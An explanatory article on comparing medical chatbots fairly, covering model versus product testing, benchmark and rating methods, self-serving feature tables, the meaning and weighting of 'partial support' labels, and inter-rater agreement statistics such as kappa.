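# How to compare medical chatbots fairly: feature tables, partial-support ratings and unverified claims

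## What is being compared when one medical chatbot is set against another?

A medical chatbot, or medical dialogue system, is software that exchanges messages or speech with a patient or clinician about health. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT alone, and doctors have adopted tools of their own. The companies and researchers behind these systems make comparative claims that one system is better than, equal to or safer than another system or clinicians. There is no accepted standard for testing these claims. *Standardizing and Scaffolding Health Care AI-Chatbot Evaluation*, a 2025 review by Hua, Xia and colleagues, found eleven frameworks for evaluating health chatbots and drew 271 separate questions from them. It also noted that users often rely on company advertisements.

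A comparison can go wrong before anyone grades an answer, because the two systems may serve different people, or the system tested may not be the one that patients and doctors use.

### Three kinds of system

Patient-facing tools take a medical history or give advice. Doctorina, from a company in Cyprus, questions a patient over several messages and then gives a leading diagnosis, alternatives, a list of tests and a first treatment. The main published test is *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026). Six of its nine authors list the company as their affiliation.

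Clinician reference tools answer professionals' questions from the medical literature. OpenEvidence, the best-known American example, is a search engine and chatbot that summarizes published evidence for clinicians. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*, 1.12 million licensed US clinicians were using it as of September 2026. In December the company began offering hospitals free integration with their electronic record systems (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*).

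General-purpose models serve either group. OpenAI, for example, offers consumers a health feature inside the ordinary ChatGPT chatbot and sells health organizations a separate version, which it describes in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*.

The user matters because a clinician can catch a mistake that a patient cannot. Handler (2026), in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, a summary of a Stanford-Harvard report, points out that no professional oversees patient-facing tools at the moment of decision. A doctor who asks about the dose of a blood thinner in kidney failure wants a number and a source. A patient with the same question may first need someone to ask what other medicines they take. The best answer for the doctor could be a poor one for the patient, so a ranking based on doctors' questions doesn't apply to tools for patients.

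### Model and product

Users interact with a product, which combines a language model with an interface, document retrieval, hidden instructions and safeguards. Product names tend to stay the same when the models change. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) lists two models for free users, GPT-5.3 Instant from March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant from May, and reports that the second did substantially better on health tests. By July, paying users had a third model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A result for "ChatGPT" from that spring therefore means little without a date, a model name and a subscription tier.

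OpenEvidence is even harder to define. In January 2026 the company described its product as a group of specialized models with a central "conductor" that routes each question to one of them. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* describes four new models released later that year. Osler, the new default, answers in under five seconds. Sackett searches for longer and takes about 30 seconds, and Snow takes five minutes to write a report. The fourth, Darwin, answered every question correctly on a well-known medical exam benchmark, but it was available only to partner institutions and researchers, not to ordinary clinicians.

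Conversely, one model can behave differently behind different interfaces. Researchers mostly test models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send thousands of questions automatically, while patients type into an app. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent the same 50 patient questions through both channels, three times each. For GPT-5.3, they also tested ChatGPT Health, the health mode inside ChatGPT, which activated for 42 of the 50 questions.

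| | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT Health | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.4, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 268 | 377 | 373 | 425 | 451 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| Answers that ask for more information | 54% | 76% | 91% | 77% | 52% |

GPT-5.3 asked for missing facts about half the time through the API, but nine times in ten in ChatGPT Health. GPT-5.4 asked more often through the API, so researchers can't apply a standard correction to API results. The medical content differed much less. On a scale where 1 means identical, the clinical concepts in GPT-5.3's API and ChatGPT answers overlapped by 0.615, compared with 0.653 for repeated runs within a single channel. The interface mainly changed how the model interacted with the user, which is a large part of a medical conversation.

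Accuracy can also differ between the API and the chat interface. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, ran nine general benchmarks, not specifically medical ones, on seven systems from three companies. API scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher than scores from the matching chat interfaces. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Companies don't disclose exactly which model version answers in the app, so the matching is approximate and may account for some of the gap. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports a large difference in a single safety behavior, with the now-outdated ChatGPT-4o referring users to help 40 times more often in the chat interface than through the API.

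For a buyer or a patient, then, the product is the right thing to compare, but testing it as a whole doesn't show why it did well. Doctorina runs on four OpenAI models. One conducts the consultation, another writes the final recommendation, and smaller ones handle jobs such as translation and references. Nkansah and colleagues tested the complete product and say they cannot separate the contribution of the models from that of the software around them.

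### How a conversation differs from an exam question

An exam question gives the patient's age, symptoms, history and test results in one paragraph, often with a list of possible answers. A patient may say only "I've had a headache since Tuesday," and the chatbot has to ask for the rest, stop when it has enough information, and give an answer the patient can understand and act on.

Nkansah and colleagues built their test around this difference. They used 150 invented primary-care cases in Polish. Each consultation opened with a complaint of one or two sentences. The other facts were in a separate file, and a language model playing the patient revealed them only in reply to questions. If a doctor or a system sent several unrelated questions at once, the simulated patient answered only one or two. Each respondent chose when to finish. Stopping too early left facts undiscovered, but a system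 could also fail by continuing too long. In two cases, GPT-5.6 Sol reached the limit of 30 exchanges without giving a final answer and scored zero on both.

Exam results are a weak guide to this skill. Handler cites a 2025 study in which models performed worse when they had to ask follow-up questions and work with incomplete information. The models tested are now out of date, and newer ones may do better, but testing habits change more slowly. Handler also cites a review of more than 500 medical AI studies, nearly half of which used exam-style questions, while only 5% used real patient data.

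Even a test built on conversation may grade only the final answer. Nkansah and colleagues scored the final diagnosis and plan, but not the quality of the questioning. The diagnosis and plan differed in quality fairly often. In 23 of 149 cases, Doctorina named the right diagnosis but was rated below "good" for its tests, its treatment or both. The school grades in the table above come from a formula based on the length of words and sentences. A low grade suggests that the text is easy to read, but doesn't show whether a frightened parent would know to leave for the hospital.

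### Four forms of comparison

The simplest form is the capability table, a grid of systems and features filled with labels instead of measurements. *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (Athni, 2026) compares five products in a similar way, by services, price and privacy status. For instance, Microsoft's Copilot Health helps users find a doctor who takes their insurance, and Verily Me has licensed clinicians review users' records. This kind of comparison shows whether a function exists, usually according to the vendor, but not how well it works, so two chatbots can both be listed as able to "interpret lab results" even if one does it badly.

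A benchmark score measures performance on a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring method. On MedQA, which uses questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, OpenEvidence's Darwin got 660 out of 660. TechTarget reports 99.7% for Claude Fable 5, 99.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 99.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The highest and lowest of these four scores differ by about six questions, so MedQA can no longer separate the leading models. OpenEvidence cautioned that such benchmarks test a model working alone, whereas in practice a physician reads the answer and decides.

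In a human rating, qualified people read and judge the answers. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) reports physicians' ratings of four chatbots on 222 patient questions. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. Newer models have since replaced all four. A rating measures expert opinion of a text, so it depends on who the experts are. It also picks up faults that an answer key would miss, such as a correct but alarming reply.

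Some tests compare clinician products with general models. NOHARM, a benchmark from researchers at Stanford, Harvard and the ARISE network, tested two of each on 1,100 real clinical cases and used roughly 13,000 physician annotations to score the answers for harm. Fortune (2026) reported that Ask, an assistant from the physician network Doximity, came first.

Studies of patient outcomes, which measure whether people fare better when the tool is in use, are the most important kind of comparison and the rarest. In Kenya, the clinic operator Penda Health and OpenAI had an AI system review urgent-care visits in the background, and Handler reports fewer diagnostic and treatment errors across tens of thousands of patients. Error rates are a closer measure of health than exam marks, but still an indirect one. Handler notes that few studies of patient-facing chatbots track missed diagnoses or later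 health.

Benchmarks, ratings and outcome studies can all be head-to-head tests, in which researchers test two or more systems on the same cases and judge them by the same method. A capability table can't be a head-to-head test because it doesn't involve testing the systems on any cases.

### Basic terms of measurement

Graders score an answer or conversation against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. For a patient with chest pain, the rubric might include "asks whether the pain spreads to the arm" and "advises emergency care." Physicians write the rubrics for HealthBench, OpenAI's health benchmark.

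A grader may place the answer on an *ordinal scale* instead of ticking off criteria. The steps on such a scale have an order but no known distance between them, as with mild, moderate and severe pain. The reviewers of Doctorina rated treatment plans from 1 (excellent) to 5 (very poor), and Nkansah and colleagues then converted the ratings to scores out of 100. They acknowledge that this assumes the step from excellent to good is as large as the step from poor to very poor. A clinician might well reject that assumption if "very poor" includes plans that could kill someone.

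In a *pairwise comparison*, the grader reads two answers to the same case, such as how to treat a urinary infection in pregnancy, and picks the better one or calls a tie. Picking a winner is easier than scoring each answer, but the winner may still be a bad answer. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) used this method with 149 physicians, and its results favored OpenEvidence over three general-purpose models. Another 2026 study of the same tool found the opposite.

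Those physicians were *blinded*, meaning they did not know which system had written which answer, whereas the reviewers in the Doctorina study could see the source. A reviewer who knows that a plan for pneumonia came from a colleague may forgive an omission that would count against software, or the other way round.

*Inter-rater agreement* is how often graders who independently judge the same items give the same rating. Suppose two doctors read 100 replies about headaches and give the same verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" on 80 of them. Their raw agreement is 80%, though researchers often correct this figure for matches expected by chance. Nkansah and colleagues kept only one rating for each output, so they could not estimate agreement.

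Doctors' time is expensive, so many evaluations now use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades the output of other models. It might check a thousand replies about chest pain for the advice to call an ambulance. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, LLM judges differed systematically from the physicians, although they generally agreed with them on the best model.

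A *confidence interval* is a range around a result that shows how much it could plausibly vary by chance. Doctorina named the right diagnosis in 82.0% of cases and the model Kimi K3 in 78.7%, a lead of 3.3 points with a 95% interval from −4.0 to 10.0. Since the range includes zero, the data don't show which of the two is better. Doctorina's lead over the eight physicians was 25.0 points, with an interval from 17.7 to 32.7. That interval reflects only chance in which cases were tested, and eight different physicians could have moved the result further.

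*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. If a licensing question about a child with a barking cough has been online for years with its answer, a model may recall "croup" without working it out. Rewording the questions is a partial check for this. Handler describes an experiment in which researchers changed multiple-choice medical questions so that the right choice became "none of the other answers." The reasoning required stayed the same, but accuracy fell sharply, by more than a third for some systems. Either memorized answers or trouble with the unfamiliar format would explain the drop.

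## What can a table of ticks and crosses show?

A capability table takes little work to make because nobody has to run the systems in it. The author chooses the systems, the features, the symbols and the source of information for each cell. Readers can see the first three choices in the table, but authors often don't state their sources, which readers need most when they want to check a cell.

Most Western authors use a tick for yes and a cross for no. Consultants and product reviewers often prefer Harvey balls, small circles that run from empty to full in quarter steps. These suit qualities that are hard to quantify, such as safety or taste. Harvey Poppel of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton usually gets the credit for inventing them in the 1970s. In East Asia a plain circle means yes. Japanese authors often use a double circle for excellent, a circle for yes, a triangle for so-so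 or partly, and a cross for no. An empty circle therefore means "none" as a Harvey ball but "yes" in a Japanese table, so a table without a key can mislead. Triangles also appear in English-language research, such as *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026), a review of medical AI agents.

### Choosing the columns after the product exists

Alec Jacobson, a computer-graphics researcher, described the main weakness of tick-and-cross tables in *Desiderata Hacking*, a 2024 post on *Alec's Weblog*. Desiderata are the properties that someone wants before looking at what is available. In practice, he argues, researchers may build something first, notice what it does well and only then look up the competition. Once they have enough columns to rule out every rival, it is tempting to stop looking for more. In the published paper, the requirements come first and the new method happens to meet them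 all. This can happen without dishonesty. Reviewers know to ask about rivals missing from the rows, but Jacobson thinks properties missing from the columns may be the more insidious problem.

His example of four methods also applies to medical chatbots. Suppose a company has built a chatbot that accepts photos, reads the patient's health record and answers in Spanish. Each of its three rivals lacks one of these features, so only the new chatbot has a tick in every column. It would lose that perfect row if someone added a fourth column for a feature it lacks.

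| | Accepts photos | Reads the health record | Answers in Spanish | Added later: alerts a clinician in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Chatbot B | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Chatbot C | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| New chatbot | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |

The new chatbot still beats A, since it has everything A has and also accepts photos. It no longer beats B or C. The new chatbot, B and C each have three ticks, and the choice between them depends on the buyer. A clinic whose patients all speak English loses nothing by choosing C. If the clinic counts the emergency alert double, B and C score four and the new chatbot scores three.

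The makers of B and C could also choose columns that favor their own products. B has the only perfect row in a table with just the Spanish and emergency columns, and C has the only one in a table with just the record and emergency columns. In general, a company can give its product the only perfect row whenever each rival lacks at least one feature that the product has. It needs just one such feature per rival, so it never needs more columns than it has rivals. Only A's maker can't do this, because the new chatbot has all of A's features. A perfect row therefore shows little more than that no listed rival has every feature the product has.

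Jacobson compares choosing favourable features for a table to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many statistical tests until one gives a significant result. Someone who runs 20 independent tests on data with no real effect, using the usual 5% threshold, has a 64% chance of getting at least one false positive. A product team makes a similar selection when it considers 20 features and prints only the four that suit it, because readers don't see the other 16.

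Adding a column can be just as self-serving as leaving one out. Jacobson gives the example of a 2007 paper in his own field, based on his memory of a conversation with one of its authors. The researchers wanted to show that no existing method had three desirable properties at once, but colleagues at Caltech told them about a new method that did. They added a fourth property, which restored their conclusion, and proved that no method could have all four. Years later, other researchers argued that a slightly different fourth property mattered more, and the Caltech method could achieve that one with little extra effort. People who compare medical chatbots have no such theorem to justify an added column, so they need to point to somebody who needs the feature.

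Jacobson would keep feature charts, just as he would keep p-values. He asks readers to look for missing rows and columns, and researchers to write down their criteria in advance, at least informally. A clinic can do the same by listing its needs before it looks at any vendor's website.

### One benchmark in four tables

Medical AI researchers who publish a new benchmark usually include a table of earlier ones. These tables compare benchmarks instead of chatbots, but researchers build them the same way, and the same benchmark often appears in several of them.

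*3MDBench* (Sviridov, Miftakhova and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of simulated telemedicine consultations and gives it the only full row of plus signs in the paper's comparison table. Three later papers include 3MDBench in their own tables. *The Dialogue That Heals* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAQuE, which tests how well a chatbot questions patients. *IMCBench* (Xenochristou, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests conversations about photos of skin conditions, and *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whole online consultations.

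| Authors of the table | Date | Full marks for 3MDBench | Full marks for the authors' own benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sviridov and colleagues | April 2025 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Gong, Wang and colleagues | September 2025 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Xenochristou and colleagues | June 2026 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Zhu and colleagues | November 2026 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The choice of columns explains most of this. Five of the eight columns in the MAQuE table are the dimensions that MAQuE itself measures. In the IMCBench table, 3MDBench would tie for first place without the column for structured health records.

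MAQuE has a perfect row in its own table, but *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026), published four months later, gives it one tick out of three, as does a paper by Zhu and colleagues. Researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group wrote both of these papers. Each paper's table puts its own benchmark on top, though the two tables share no feature columns. In the MedDialogRubrics table, two older benchmarks, HealthBench and LLM-Mini-CEX, also have all three ticks. MedDialogRubrics comes out ahead because of a further column for the number of scoring criteria, where it has 60,000 and HealthBench has 48,562. More criteria aren't necessarily better, and language models drafted the 60,000 before clinical experts refined them.

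The 3MDBench table also has no row for LLM-Mini-CEX, which tests diagnostic conversations, even though Sviridov and colleagues adapted their own quality criteria from it. None of the rivals listed gets a plus for testing the quality of the consultation.

Researchers need not be cynical to choose columns that give their own benchmark a full row of ticks. They build a benchmark to fill a gap, so their columns naturally describe that gap, and readers can quickly see what is new. But it is a mistake to read the full row as a measure of quality.

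Some of these authors also make their cells easy to check. Zhu and colleagues explain what each column covers and use a tick to mean that a benchmark's main procedure explicitly assesses that feature. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) mostly replaces ticks with named categories, such as the kinds of data a system must process, and gives rules for counting them. Under one rule, looking up a record while treating a patient doesn't count as a separate data-management task.

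### What a tick leaves out

Xenochristou and colleagues gave all eight of their models the same kind of input, a patient's photo and health record, so a capability table would have shown identical ticks for all of them, but the models behaved quite differently. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on safety. GPT-5.2 ranked second to last on safety but was the best at handling uncertainty. Newer models have since replaced both. Zhu and colleagues gave their models tools for looking up documents, placing orders and arranging follow-up. The best configuration in their main comparison passed on clinical decisions, communication and tool use together in only 23.4% of cases. Some of the models that made the strongest clinical decisions were poor at using the tools, so a tick for "can place orders" would have been true but unhelpful for them.

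The label itself may be ambiguous. Xenochristou and colleagues list HealthBench as "multi-turn", while Zhu and colleagues point out that it supplies a conversation and scores only the next reply. Both descriptions are correct, but the first would mislead someone looking for a test in which the chatbot conducts the whole consultation.

Negative entries are less reliable than positive ones. A vendor's manual can establish that a product accepts photos, but the product may accept them even if the manual doesn't mention them. An author who enters a cross in that case treats "not documented" as "absent". The MedDialogRubrics table has a similar problem in its column for the number of criteria, where a dash has two meanings. For an exam benchmark with no criteria, the dash means none. It can't mean that for LLM-Mini-CEX, because the same table has a tick for its criteria, and Sviridov and colleagues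 put the number at 24.

Even a correct cell can go out of date. The symptom checker Ada dropped Romanian and Swahili from its app, then restored both in the same year after users complained. A table with a Swahili column would have needed two corrections. Whole products also disappear. According to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025), the maker of the mental-health chatbot Woebot planned to retire its app on June 30, 2025. In January 2026, *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) still called Woebot "widely used" and filled in its checklist largely from the company's own statements.

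Adding up ticks can also count related features twice. *DeepSAGE* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of a counseling chatbot that follows the stages of a first session of cognitive behavioral therapy. One column of its table shows whether the system chooses a therapeutic aim for each reply, such as clarifying or offering support. The next shows whether it learned how to choose. A system can't get the second tick without the first, so a total rewards the same design decision twice. The layout makes sense for the paper's experiment, which tested all the versions to show what each one added, but it works badly as a scorecard.

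Jacobson notes that authors can make the same argument in prose instead of a table. *Agentic-AI Healthcare* (Shehab, 2025) describes a prototype whose selling points are privacy, explanations and support for English, French and Arabic. It faults existing systems for weak privacy, poor explanations and too few languages, and says that two commercial products, Babylon Health and Ada, mainly serve English-speaking populations. That may be true of their users, but Ada had added Spanish, Portuguese and French by October 2018 (HIT Consultant, 2018), and after restoring Romanian and Swahili it had seven languages to the prototype's three. A table comparing the two would favor the prototype if it had a column for Arabic, but Ada if it counted languages.

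### Two vendors' comparisons

Pabau sells software that clinics use for bookings, patient records and reminders. Its *6 Chatbots in healthcare* (2026) compares six products and adds a row for Pabau itself. The caption of its feature matrix cites each vendor's own documentation, reviewed in August 2026, which already makes it better than a table with no source or date.

All six chatbots fail on the same point because none of them writes to a private practice's patient record without custom work. Keeping that record is Pabau's main business. The wording is also narrow, since it covers only what works "out of the box" at a private practice. Several of the six are sold mainly to hospitals, insurers or employers, which may have developers to do the custom work, so this failure matters less to those customers.

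The choice of rows also helps Pabau. The list includes a mental-health chatbot, symptom checkers and a Microsoft toolkit for building bots, but no other practice-management system. Those systems are Pabau's closest competitors, and some might well pass the test that all six chatbots fail.

Pabau also knows its own plans, whereas it knows its rivals from their published documents. The summary table lists Pabau's "AI Receptionist" as a feature that books, reschedules and cancels appointments during a call. Much further down, the page gives the start of the rollout as mid-September 2026, after the August review. A rival's unreleased feature could not have appeared in the table. The ratings column also mixes sources, with Ada's 3.8 from Trustpilot, Infermedica's 4.4 from G2 and Pabau's 4.7 from Capterra. Ada's and Pabau's reviewers were judging different things, since Ada's reviewed its app and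 Pabau's commented on matters like staff onboarding.

Pabau does list the later rollout among its "honest caveats". It also warns buyers that "integration available" can mean anything from a full two-way connection to a simple one-way trigger, and this warning applies to its own table too.

Medical Chat (2026) compares its chatbot with WebMD's symptom checker on a plainer "us versus them" page. The table has three rows, on depth of interaction, fit with healthcare work and use of evidence, and its cells contain phrases instead of ticks. Under evidence, Medical Chat is "designed around cited medical context and references", whereas WebMD offers "primarily educational symptom information". A reader can't test either phrase, and no cell has a source. None of the four references at the end of the page is about WebMD's tool. One is Medical Chat's own result from January 2024, 98.1% on questions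 from the US medical licensing exam, but the page gives no WebMD figure for comparison. The page's named reviewer is Medical Chat's founder and chief executive.

The table omits price, languages and emergency advice. Any of these could matter more to a patient than the three rows the company chose.

### Where a feature table works well

Healthify's *Ada*, a page on a New Zealand health information site, lists yes-or-no facts about the Ada app. The app requires a login, has a privacy policy, needs internet access and has no password protection. Anyone with a phone can check most of these in a few minutes, and two people would almost certainly get the same answers. Languages, image input and access to health records can be just as easy to check if the table's author defines each feature. "Reads records", for example, could mean that a patient uploads a file or that the chatbot connects directly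 to the hospital's system.

Features like these are useful for drawing up a shortlist. A clinic in Tanzania whose patients speak Swahili can rule out every chatbot that doesn't support the language, however good its diagnoses are in English. It can then test the remaining two or three on real consultations. To draw up the shortlist, the clinic doesn't need to add up ticks or decide how many languages are worth one health-record connection.

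Some of these facts also matter for safety. When Xenochristou and colleagues withheld the health record from four of their models, average safety scores fell by 0.23 on a five-point scale, and withholding the photo lowered them by 0.18. Buyers therefore have good reason to ask whether a chatbot can use a health record.

A small mark can also show that a cell is less certain than the others. In one of his first papers, Jacobson put an asterisk beside a "yes" that rested on experiments rather than a proof. The claim turned out to be false almost immediately after publication. He regrets misleading his readers but is glad he included the asterisk, because it left a clear record of what he and his colleagues knew at the time.

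## What does "partially supported" mean?

Suppose a capability table gives a half-mark, such as a triangle, to three chatbots in the column "alerts a clinician in an emergency". Chatbot X sends alerts for chest pain but not for suicidal thoughts, a gap that a clinic could cover with a crisis line. Chatbot Y sends alerts for both kinds of emergency but misses one in three cases. A clinic can't plan around that, because it doesn't know in advance which patients the chatbot will miss. Chatbot Z has an alert that its maker has shown only in a demonstration. It might work perfectly or not at all, so the clinic would have to test it.

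The same mark therefore stands for a missing part of the function in X, poor reliability in Y and weak evidence in Z. A written rule for the column would tell readers which meaning the author intended, but even authors who publish their rules can mix these meanings.

### The rules behind 1,421 labels

Shubham Vatsal, Harsh Dubey and Aditi Singh published unusually detailed rules for these ratings in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*. They reviewed studies of medical agents, systems in which a language model directs the work and can use tools, keep a memory or take actions. From 137 articles they kept 49 studies, published between October 2023 and June 2025. They labeled each study as full, partial or none on 29 features, for a total of 1,421 labels.

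The general rules are mostly about evidence. A feature counts as full if it works from end to end and the paper gives explicit procedures and demonstrations. It counts as none if the paper asserts that a mechanism exists but describes no concrete procedure or evaluation. It counts as partial by default when the claim is only implicit, which includes claims that rest solely on simulation or on ablations (experiments that remove one component to see what changes).

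Each feature also has its own rule, with its own wording of "partial", and most of these rules are about function.

| Feature | What earns a partial label | What the label describes |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational mode | Several rounds of exchange, but mostly a fixed workflow that easily loses context | Limited or unreliable function |
| Perception | Competent handling of text, with little combining of text, images and other inputs | Limited function |
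| Clinical documentation | Basic or narrow handling of records, or use of simulated records | Limited function or weak evidence |
| Multi-agent design | "Ambiguous or superficial coordination" between agents | Limited function or the coder's own doubt |
| Bias and fairness | Removing patients' identities from data, or merely acknowledging that bias is a concern | A different safeguard or a statement of concern |
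| Privacy | Removing identities from a dataset, or a general claim such as "HIPAA compliant" | A limited safeguard or an unsupported claim |

The rule for conversational ability is one of the clearer ones. An agent gets a full label if it has a turn-based interface that keeps track of the context and lets a user resume after an interruption. An agent that only answers single queries is labeled as having no conversational ability. Full labels went to 43% of the studies and partial labels to three studies (6%). Even here, the partial label could mean either a rigid script or a poor memory. A chatbot that forgets a patient's allergy could cause harm, which is more serious than the annoyance a rigid script may cause.

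The partial label is harder to interpret for clinical documentation. Twelve studies have it, and a system could get it either by handling only prescriptions from real patients or by handling complete but fictional records. A hospital would want to know which, but can't tell from the label.

The general and specific rules sometimes conflict. Under the general rule, a claim without evidence should count as no support, but under the privacy rule, an unsupported claim of compliance with HIPAA, the American health privacy law, counts as partial. Simulation-only evidence should also count as partial, but under the patient interaction rule, "dynamic symptom simulation" counts as full. Agent Hospital, a simulated hospital in which language models play the patients, is marked as full in that column.

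Vatsal, Dubey and Singh acknowledge much of this. They write that the labels are "not strictly mutually exclusive", that full can overlap with partial and partial with none, and that readers should treat the labels as decision aids instead of hard thresholds. That is reasonable for an overview of a research field. The overlap matters more to a buyer using the table to choose between two systems, because an equally sensible reading of a paper could change a rating.

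The overlap matters more for some of the review's findings than for others. About 98% of the studies have no way to detect drift, which is a gradual change in patients, records or guidelines that can make a system less accurate. About 92% have no agents that start work in response to an outside event, such as a new lab result. Removing the partial label would barely change these figures. The same is true of the most common strengths, since 82% of studies fully use several specialized agents and 76% fully draw on outside knowledge.

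Safety guardrails are fully supported in 6% of studies, partially supported in 29% and unsupported in 65%. Writers could therefore use the table correctly and report that either 6% or 35% of medical agents have guardrails, depending on whether they count partial support. The partial label covers isolated filters and occasional human review without systematic testing, so the higher figure is weak evidence of safety. For central coordination of agents, partial is the most common label, at 57%. Medical question answering or decision support is fully supported in 57% of studies, but treatment planning in only 20%. All these percentages describe research papers, not the products that patients and clinicians can use.

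The review doesn't show whether other people would have assigned the same labels. Three reviewers screened the initial pool, with at least two reading each paper, and settled disagreements in joint meetings, but this process checked only which papers to include. The review says the coders applied common rules when labeling and recorded brief reasons, but it reports no figure for agreement between them, and its tables contain symbols without the reasons.

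### Low, medium and high

An older scheme avoids some of these problems. In *Chatbots as conversational healthcare services*, Jovanović, Baez and Casati (2020) screened 225 chatbots, found 158 relevant to health, and rated 45 popular ones as low, medium or high on design features such as empathy, error recovery and explainability. A chatbot is low on explainability if it gives no explanation for its decisions, medium if it provides some evidence but omits important details, and high if it explains its major decisions.

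In this scheme, a "medium" rating means that a function is partly present. The researchers examined public chatbots and their dialogs instead of relying on papers about them, so they were less likely to rate a feature medium just because it was poorly documented.

The names can still mislead. "Low" means that the chatbot doesn't explicitly address the feature, though the word suggests a small amount. "High" requires explanations of only major decisions, so it may be easier to earn than "full". Anyone who merged this table with the 2026 review by translating low, medium and high into none, partial and full would treat different standards as equal.

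Jovanović and colleagues report 90% agreement between two researchers on sorting chatbots into roles such as diagnosis and therapy, but that figure doesn't cover the ratings. They also didn't check whether the chatbots' medical content was accurate, so a symptom checker that clearly explained a wrong diagnosis could still rate high on explainability.

### What is half a feature worth?

Some authors and buyers turn the labels into numbers and add them up. They usually count full support as 1 and no support as 0, but they still have to decide what number to give partial support.

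For example, two systems might be rated on eight features. System A is labeled "full" on four and "none" on the other four. System B is labeled "full" on one and "partial" on the other seven.

| Value of a partial label | System A | System B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | A |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2.75 | A |
| 3/7, or about 0.43 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | B |
| 0.75 | 4 | 6.25 | B |

If a partial label is worth *w* points, B's total is 1 + 7*w*, which equals A's total of 4 when *w* is 3/7. B wins if *w* is higher and A wins if it is lower, even though the products are the same. A vendor that sells B could pick 0.5, which gives B 4.5 points, simply because it looks like the natural value for partial support.

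The labels form an ordinal scale, so if no support scores 0 and full support scores 1, partial support could score anything in between. The right score depends on how much the buyer loses when a feature is incomplete, and labeling more features wouldn't help determine that.

That loss can vary by buyer and by column. A chatbot that understands Spanish but replies in English may be nearly as good as a full Spanish version for a bilingual patient, but useless to someone who reads only Spanish. Chatbot Y's unreliable emergency alert could be worse than no alert if nurses trust it and stop checking messages. Its value would then be negative, and no single *w* could be right for the whole table.

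A system's total is a weighted average of two counts, the number of full features and the number of features that are at least partial. A system that leads on both counts therefore wins whatever value between 0 and 1 partial features get. In the example, A leads four to one on full features, but B leads eight to four on features that are at least partial. Printing both counts would show readers that the result depends on the scoring.

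In *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, the ranking of two features depends on how much a partial label is worth. Outside knowledge has a full label in 76% of studies and a partial one in 2%. Perception, the processing of inputs such as text and images, has a full label in about 46% and a partial one in about 55%. If a partial label is worth 0.5, outside knowledge looks better developed, but if it is worth roughly 0.6, perception does. The paper avoids this problem by reporting the labels separately and not calculating a total.

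### Would another coder choose the same label?

Even a sensible scoring rule is no use if the labels depend on who assigns them. Raw agreement between two coders can hide this problem, because they often match by chance when one label is very common.

In a hypothetical example, two coders label the same 100 cells as "full" or "not full", which combines partial and none for simplicity. Each coder marks 80 cells as full, and their labels match on 80 of the 100 cells.

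| | Coder 2: full | Coder 2: not full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: full | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Coder 1: not full | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If both coders had assigned labels at random while still marking 80% of cells as full, they would both have chosen "full" in 64% of cells (0.8 × 0.8) and "not full" in 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so chance alone would produce 68% agreement.

A statistic called kappa corrects for this. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for researchers, defines it as the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Here, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

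The table shows why the value is low. The two coders matched well on the easy cells, but in 30 cells at least one of them gave less than a full mark, and they agreed on only ten of those. Readers most need a reliable label in these doubtful cells.

Researchers often describe these numbers in words. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how doctors classify broken shoulders, uses a common scheme in which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", but acknowledges that the categories are arbitrary.

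The value also depends on how chance is defined. If chance means that each coder tosses a fair coin, chance agreement is 50% and the same 100 cells give a kappa of 0.60. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* notes recent criticism of the usual version, Cohen's kappa, and the growing popularity of an alternative from the statistician Kilem Gwet. Gwet's method puts chance agreement at 32% in this example, which raises the result to 0.71. An author who reports "kappa" without saying which kind could have chosen the version that gives the highest result.

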